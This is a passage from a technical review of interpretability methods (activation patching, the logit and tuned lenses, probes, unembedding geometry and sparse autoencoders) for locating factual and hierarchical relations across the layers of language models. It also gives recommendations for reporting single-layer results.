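Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) also challenge the idea of one continuous block of layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, they looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject has to pass through in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first froze the subject's state after a given layer and copied it to all later layers. For most facts, the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer was in the early to middle layers, and the subject needed no further processing after it.

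They then test which of the layers up to that point are necessary. In their example, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the subject needs no processing after layer 9. They send Merkel's state through only some of the layers and fill the gaps with states from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary. In this example, the search keeps layer 4 and then layer 8, and skips the layers between them.

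Most facts needed more than one layer, and the necessary layers often weren't next to each other. For most facts, at least one alternative set of layers also worked, usually longer and deeper than the one the model normally uses. This complicates any claim that a model stores "Osaka is in Japan" at a particular layer. Removing that layer might have no effect because another set can replace it, and restoring it alone might not be enough.

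*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts whose answer depends on a date, such as which country a city belonged to in 1980. In four models, the date influenced the answer partly through the subject's last token and partly by a direct route to the end of the prompt. The models used both routes for most prompts, and the routes' contributions added up.

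### One layer, two token positions

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) shows most clearly why a layer number means little without a token position. Agarwal took pairs of prompts such as "capital of France" and "capital of Japan" and patched the hidden state from the Japan prompt into the France prompt, either at the country's name or at the last token.

In the early and middle layers, patching the country's name changed the answer to Tokyo in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the last token worked in about 2%. In the late layers, patching the last token worked in 88% to 97% of cases, and patching the name in 2% to 4%. Which layers appear to matter therefore depends on which token a researcher patches.

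Agarwal also tested at which layer the relation takes effect. He patched the last token from a prompt about the language of France into one about its capital, and checked whether the model answered "French". The table gives the layer where this began to work reliably, and the layers where the answer came to depend on the last token instead of the country's name. Relative depth is in parentheses.

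| Model | Layers | Relation takes effect | Control passes to the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 (0.21) | 18–20 (0.64–0.71) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 (0.31) | 20–22 (0.63–0.69) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 (0.44) | 32 (0.89) |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 (0.44) | 24–26 (0.75–0.81) |

This order agrees with Geva and colleagues, who found that the relation reaches the last token before the subject does. The exact layer for the relation depends on the definition of "reliably". Agarwal required a success rate above 40% at two tested layers in a row. With a threshold of 50%, the relation would take effect at layer 14 in Llama-3.2-3B instead of layer 6. The order stayed the same in all four models at every threshold he tried.

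A control rules out that the middle layers just copy the other prompt's answer. When Agarwal patched in the last token from a prompt about the language of Japan at these layers, the model mostly answered "French". The patch had carried over the relation but left France as the subject. The answer switched to "Japanese" only when the patch was applied at later layers.

Agarwal treats the early success of patching at the country's name as evidence that the answer is already available there. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the model could still work out the capital from the patched name, as with Osaka and Lyon. The freezing test of Hochman and colleagues is better for finding when the subject's state is ready, because it stops all further processing at the subject's position. Even then, the model might do some of the remaining computation at the last token, so the subject's state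 can be sufficient for the answer without containing it.

For "Osaka is part of", a study could report the layer after which "Osaka" needs no further processing, the layer where information about the relation is added at "of", or the layer where changing "Osaka" stops affecting the answer. Almeida and colleagues patched only the noun, and their center of mass combines the first and last of these layers with everything in between. An earlier center for "turmeric" than for "spice" could mean that the model finishes processing "turmeric" at an earlier layer, or that information about it reaches later tokens at an earlier layer.

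The role of each position also depends on whether it can attend to later words. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models in which the subject's position can do so. Attention brought the wording of the relation into the subject's state at the first layer, and letting the subject's position attend only to those words preserved 84% of the effect. In such a model, the state at "Osaka" can already be specific to the question about its country. The same could happen in a decoder-only model if the prompt put the relation first, as in "The country that contains Osaka is".

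Agarwal's prompts covered capitals, languages, verb forms, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols, but not is-a or part-of relations. The same experiment would be easy to run on hierarchies. For part-of relations, one could patch "Osaka" into "Lyon is part of" at every layer, do the same for the last token, and compare the curves for countries and continents. For is-a relations, one could replace "turmeric is a kind of" with "salmon is a kind of" and measure the parent category as the answer instead of a color.

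## How the two kinds of analysis differ, and what a study of one layer can show

Park and colleagues studied the unembedding matrix, while most other work on hierarchies has studied hidden states. The two approaches can give different answers for the same model without either being wrong. A direction for "animal" in the matrix concerns the words the model might produce next, while a probe at layer 12 concerns what the hidden state contains about the words already processed. Researchers have tried to connect the two by multiplying hidden states from intermediate layers with the unembedding matrix, but the results are often unreliable in early layers. If a study of hidden states covers only one layer, its findings may not hold for the rest of the model.

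### The matrix and the hidden states compared

| | Unembedding analysis | Layer-by-layer probing |
|---|---|---|
| Object studied | one fixed vector per token | one hidden state per token position, layer and prompt |
| Concepts covered | categories with enough single-token words | any concept that a prompt can name |
| Labels | word lists, usually from WordNet | labeled words or pairs, usually from WordNet |
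| Inner product | researchers have to choose one | the probe learns its own weights |
| Typical false positive | right angles that follow from nested word lists | memorized words, or structure already in the embedding |
| Meaning of a negative result | no single direction raises all members evenly in the output | this probe found nothing at this layer and position |

Park and colleagues don't train a classifier, but their analysis of the matrix still uses labels, because they fit each direction to a list of words from WordNet. Their method doesn't need text. The model never has to run, so the wording of a prompt can't affect the result as it did in the tests by Diera and Scherp. But the amount of data is fixed. The matrix has one vector for "dog" and a few more for forms like "dogs" and "Dog", while a probe can use the states for "dog" from a thousand sentences. Those states aren't a thousand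 independent examples, but using states from different sentences allows a study to compare the senses of a word like "bank".

A linear probe also avoids the problem of choosing an inner product. Suppose that someone replaced every state $h$ at layer 12 with $Bh$, where $B$ is an invertible matrix. A probe with weights $W$ could switch to the weights $WB^{-1}$ and make exactly the same predictions, because

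$$(W B^{-1})(B h) = W h.$$

In principle, the probe's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the angles between states, so a successful probe shows only that flat boundaries can separate the classes, not that the directions for parents and children are at right angles. In practice, accuracy depends on the angles a little, because training usually penalizes large weights.

Untrained models are a useful control for both methods. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* used a random matrix as such a control and found much the same right angles as in Gemma's matrix. An untrained model's hidden states still have different vectors for different words, so a probe could memorize which of its training words are animals, but its accuracy on new words should fall to roughly chance.

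A missing direction in the matrix doesn't mean that the model lacks the relation. To complete "A wheel is part of a" with "car", the model needs a final state that has a large inner product with the vector for "car". The layers can compute such a state from this particular prompt, even if no general direction links parts to wholes.

### Why Park's procedure needs the last layer

Sakata and colleagues left Park's method out of their comparison because it does not apply to intermediate layers. They don't explain why, but the definition of a category vector depends on the step from the last state to the scores. In that step, adding a vector $v$ to the rescaled state changes the score of token $y$ by $v \cdot u_y$, whatever the text is. After layer 12 of 32, the state still passes through 20 more layers, so the effect of adding a vector can vary with the context.

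Suppose one coordinate $x$ of the state at layer 12 measures how strongly the text concerns animals, and the later layers raise the scores of animal words by $\max(0, x - 1)$. Adding 1 to $x$ raises those scores by 1 in a context where $x$ is 2, but changes nothing where $x$ is 0. Park's definition requires the vector for "animal" to make animal words more likely in every context, so this direction would fail the definition even though the model uses it.

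The estimation method doesn't carry over either. Whitening needs the mean and covariance of the vectors for the whole vocabulary, and layer 12 has no fixed list of vectors. A researcher would have to whiten the hidden states from a chosen set of texts, and different texts would give different angles. The argument that unrelated concepts are perpendicular wouldn't apply to the result.

The vectors also represent different things. The unembedding vector of "dog" determines the score of "dog" as the next word. The model uses the state at "dog" in "She walked her dog" to predict what comes after it, such as "home". Even if both spaces had a direction for "animal", it would indicate an upcoming animal word in the unembedding space and one that has just appeared in the state space.

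One workaround is to compute the whitening from the unembedding matrix and apply the matching transformation to the states at layer 12. The dimensions fit because all layers add to the same vector. But this assumes that a direction means the same at layer 12 as at the last layer. The most common way of reading middle layers makes the same assumption.

### The logit lens

A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's final step to the state after an earlier layer:

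$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_{\ell}) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell}).$$

The rows of $W_U$ are the unembedding vectors, so the result is a score for every token. The last hidden state equals $h_{\ell}$ plus everything the later layers add, and the lens in effect sets those additions to zero. Geva and colleagues used this method to list the words associated with "Iron Man", and Merullo and colleagues used it to follow the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

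*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but not for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022, the lens often gave the input token the highest score in more than half of the layers.

The lens can be misleading in a study of hierarchies. Gemma 2B uses one matrix for input and output, so before the first layer, the state for "dog" points the same way as the unembedding vector of "dog". The lens will tend to give high scores to words with similar vectors, so the parent concept, "animal", could rank highly before any layer has run, for the reasons that *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* describes.

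Belrose and colleagues give two main reasons why the lens misreads earlier layers. The first is that the later layers' additions may not average to zero. Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that the unembedding vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "dog" and $(0, 1)$ for "the", and that the state after layer 12 is $(2, 3)$. The lens ranks "the" first, by 3 to 2. If the later layers add about $(2, -2)$ in almost every text, the final state is about $(4, 1)$ and the model predicts "dog".

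Second, layers can represent the same information in different directions. If layer 12 and the last layer store the same information with the two coordinates swapped, a state of $(1, 4)$ at layer 12 becomes $(4, 1)$ at the last layer. The lens again gives "the" when the model will go on to predict "dog". Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the hidden states differs more between layers that are further apart. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance, which would also distort whitening of the states there.

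The lens also favors certain words regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large sample and compared the averages with those of the last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the difference was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. If "animal" were one of the favored words, it would score highly after both "beagle" and "wheel", so a study of hierarchies should also apply the lens to unrelated words.

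*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the lens as most informative in the last third of a network. It suggests that earlier layers may store information in directions perpendicular to the unembedding matrix. This is unlikely to be literally true, because the matrix has many more token vectors than each vector has coordinates, so normally no direction is perpendicular to all of them. But a direction can affect the token scores too little to visibly change their ranking.

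### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for both problems with a matrix $A_{\ell}$ and a constant $b_{\ell}$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h_{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell} h_{\ell} + b_{\ell}).$$

The constant $(2, -2)$ would give the right answer in the first example above, and a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would give it in the second. Training adjusts $A_{\ell}$ and $b_{\ell}$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, without changing the model. Training uses ordinary text without category labels, so the lens can't memorize a list of animals from WordNet.

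The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, and with much less bias, in the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also removed the hidden-state directions that most affected the lens. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the lens seems to rely on information that the model uses.

The tuned lens is limited as a tool for studying hierarchies because it is trained to predict the next word at every position. In "Osaka is part of", the word after "Osaka" is "is", so the absence of "Japan" from the lens's prediction at "Osaka" is not evidence that the state lacks that information. The lens is better suited to the last position, where the next word is the parent, "Japan".

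A tuned lens may show the answer without the steps that lead to it. Barez and colleagues warn that its learned maps can hide intermediate computation, and cite evidence from 2026 that the tuned lens skips more of it than the logit lens does. In Merullo and colleagues' example, a tuned lens could show "Warsaw" at layers where the logit lens still shows "Poland", if a linear map can already predict "Warsaw" from the state at those layers. The tuned lens would then forecast the output accurately but hide the intermediate step through "Poland".

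The tuned lens isn't always an improvement, either. *LatentLens* (2026) compared it with the logit lens on visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 percentage points in one of four models and did worse in the other three. In one of those three, it did better in the early layers but lost 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. *LatentLens* trained the tuned lens on about 1.15 million visual tokens, while the original recipe used about 65 million text tokens, which may explain part of the result. Images are also a very different input from the names of animals and cities.

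### Applying a lens to hierarchies

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens to plot how often the correct token has the highest score at each layer, over a set of prompts with known answers. Prompts such as "A beagle is a kind of" would give such an accuracy curve for is-a relations, and prompts such as "Osaka is part of" would give one for part-of relations. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test on animals and their hypernyms, but GPT-2 Medium got most of the questions wrong, so the results are weak evidence about models that answer correctly.

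The curve would not be directly comparable with a probe's accuracy, because the lens has to rank "dog" above every other token in the vocabulary. "Hound" or "small" would count as errors, even though both are sensible continuations. A probe that chooses among five continents has an easier task. The lens also works only when each parent is a single token, which rules out "Eastern Asia".

A less strict test would use the matrix to measure how far a state points towards a whole category:

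$$a_{\ell} = \mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell}) \cdot (\bar{u}_{\mathrm{animal}} - \bar{u}_{\mathrm{other}}).$$

Here $\bar{u}_{\mathrm{animal}}$ is the average unembedding vector of the animal words and $\bar{u}_{\mathrm{other}}$ that of other words. This is a linear probe whose weights come from the unembedding matrix instead of from training on hidden states. If a trained probe detected animals at layer 12 but $a_{12}$ did not, layer 12 would contain the information in a different direction from the one the output uses. If both succeeded, the direction Park and colleagues study would already be present at that layer.

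### What one layer can establish

Suppose a study trains a probe on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the probe correctly classifies nouns as animals or non-animals when tested on words that were not in its training data. This shows that the information is present at layer 12 for the prompts and token positions the study used, regardless of the results from other layers.

Information found in one layer may also be present in others. Each layer adds to the existing state, so neighboring states are usually similar. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying the tuned lens for one layer of Pythia 12B to the states of other layers. The lens usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, and it lost less accuracy when the two layers had more similar covariances (rank correlation −0.78). A relation that a linear probe can read at layer 12 will therefore often be readable at layers 11 and 13 too.

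The result also does not show that layer 12 produced the information, which could have come from the embedding or from layer 3. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information at layer 12, and its result depends on which token the researchers change, as Agarwal's experiments showed.

A failed probe at layer 12 is harder to interpret. The relation might be easy to read at layer 20 or at another token, or the probe might have had too few examples. Diera and Scherp also found that accuracy for a pair and for its reverse often peaked at different layers. A study that examined only the best layer for "beagle, dog" could therefore underestimate how well the model represents "dog, beagle" and wrongly conclude that the model confuses the two directions.

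### The middle-layer rule

Studies limited to one layer often use the middle one. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* did this for Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, so the weak fit it found there may not be typical of nearby layers.

The layers that Sakata and colleagues selected for the child's state show how far the rule can be off:

| Model | Layers | Middle layer | Selected layer |
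|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 14 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 18 | 20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 20 | 25 |

The rule picks a layer that is too late for both Llama models and too early for both Qwen3 models. Another fixed proportion wouldn't solve this, because moving it closer to one family's layers would move it further from the other's. The average relative depth of the selected layers is almost exactly 0.5, but none of the four models' selected layers is at that depth.

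The selected layers are an imperfect standard because Sakata and colleagues chose them for a combination of decoding and steering. Studying layer 16 instead of layer 12 hardly matters if the scores are nearly equal from layer 10 to layer 18, but it could miss much of the effect if they fall quickly after layer 12.

Some models may not have a single best region. A forum post describes classifiers trained on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, to detect relations between two items and analogies among four. The relations included whether an object belongs in a scene and whether an animal would eat a certain food. Accuracy peaked at layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. Qwen 2.5 72B showed the same two peaks, but DeepSeek-V2.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B did not.

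This is informal evidence, and none of the tests concerned category membership. The peaks were clearer in the separate outputs of attention and the MLPs than in the complete hidden state. If is-a relations followed the same pattern, a study of the middle layer, layer 40, would miss both peaks, and a study of layer 20 would examine the dip between them.

The same author added about 100 words of filler after the items and trained the classifiers on the state at the last filler word. In Llama 3.2 3B, the information about the items was clearest at later layers with the filler than without it. The best layer for reading a concept can therefore depend on how far the measured token is from the concept.

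### Sparse autoencoders trained on one layer

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without category labels, so they could in principle reveal a hierarchy that no database lists. But researchers usually train each one on the states from a single layer, so its features describe only that layer. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the overall arrangement of the features changes with depth. Their spread is most concentrated in relatively few directions in the middle layers. A pattern among features at layer 12 may therefore be absent at layer 25.

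An autoencoder can also miss a hierarchy that is present in its data. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *From Flat to Hierarchical* with artificial data built from 20 concepts. Eleven are at the upper level, and three of those have three children each. Every data point is a weighted sum of the vectors of its active concepts, and a child is active only when its parent is.

Two standard autoencoders merged the children's features with those of their parents, a problem known as feature absorption. Suppose the parent's vector is $(1, 0)$, the child's is $(0, 1)$, and a data point containing both is $(1.5, 1.5)$. The autoencoder can reproduce this point with a single merged feature along $(0.71, 0.71)$, and training rewards it for using few features. In a language model, the feature for "dog" might absorb part of "animal", and the feature for "animal" would then respond too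 weakly to dogs. A researcher looking for one feature that responds to all animals could conclude that the layer doesn't encode the category, even though a linear probe could detect it there.

Costa and colleagues propose an autoencoder that selects features one at a time. At each step, it selects the feature that best matches what remains of the state and subtracts that feature's contribution. For a data point $(2, 1.5)$, it would first select the parent, which leaves $(0, 1.5)$, and then the child. This method recovered the artificial hierarchy perfectly when concepts on the same level had correlations of 0 or 0.3, but only partly at 0.6. At 0.9, all the methods did badly.

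These experiments show that the method can find a hierarchy of a certain form, but not that language models contain one. The assumed form differs from the one that Park and colleagues propose. Costa and colleagues require concepts at different levels to be perpendicular, and describe this as a paraphrase of Park's result. In Park's theory, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal", but not to the vector for "mammal" itself. The child vectors in the artificial data correspond to such steps, not to whole categories.

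The method itself also favors right angles. If $r$ is the current remainder and $d$ the chosen feature, scaled to length 1, then the next remainder is perpendicular to $d$ whatever the data:

$$d \cdot \bigl(r - (d \cdot r)\,d\bigr) = d \cdot r - d \cdot r = 0.$$

The next feature has to match this remainder, so it will tend to be nearly perpendicular to $d$ as well. Costa and colleagues found that the features their method selects together overlap less than those of standard autoencoders. The procedure itself could cause this, so the result needn't reflect how the model organizes concepts. They acknowledge that they chose the method because its assumptions suit hierarchical features.

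Most of their tests on trained networks used the final layers of image models. The only language model they examined has four layers and about a million parameters, and was trained on simple children's stories. They took its states after layer 2, another case of the middle-layer rule, and measured reconstruction error and the relations among features. They did not test any pairs of parent and child concepts. The work provides no evidence about which layers of a language model encode is-a or part-of relations, though Sakata and colleagues cite it alongside Park's as a study of how models encode hierarchy.

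### Reporting a single-layer result

Sometimes it is only practical to study one layer in detail, for instance when every layer would need its own autoencoder. A simple linear probe takes little compute, so researchers could still run one at every layer, use the resulting curve to choose which layer to study, and publish the whole curve so that readers can see any second peak or plateau. The words they use to choose the layer should differ from those in the final test. Otherwise the chosen layer will look better than it is, because part of its lead over the other layers will be due to chance.

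The report should also state the token position and explain how it handles names with several tokens. Repeating the sweep at a second position, such as the end of the prompt, would show whether the choice of layer depends on the token position.

Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto compared fixed word vectors with two other types of model in a 2021 study of is-a relations, which Cao and colleagues review. They ran the same kind of probe on 230,215 hypernym pairs, and models trained to fill in masked words generally did best. A study of one layer, though, should use the model's own embedding as its baseline. For a name like "New York City", this could be the average of its tokens' embeddings.

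The peak layer needs an interval as well. Researchers can resample the words many times, recompute the curve each time and record which layer comes out best. If 95% of the results for a 32-layer model fall between layers 9 and 18, the data aren't enough to distinguish layer 12 from layer 16, and the study should report the range instead of a single layer. If the results fall into two separate groups, the study should report both, because a single interval would also cover the dip between them.
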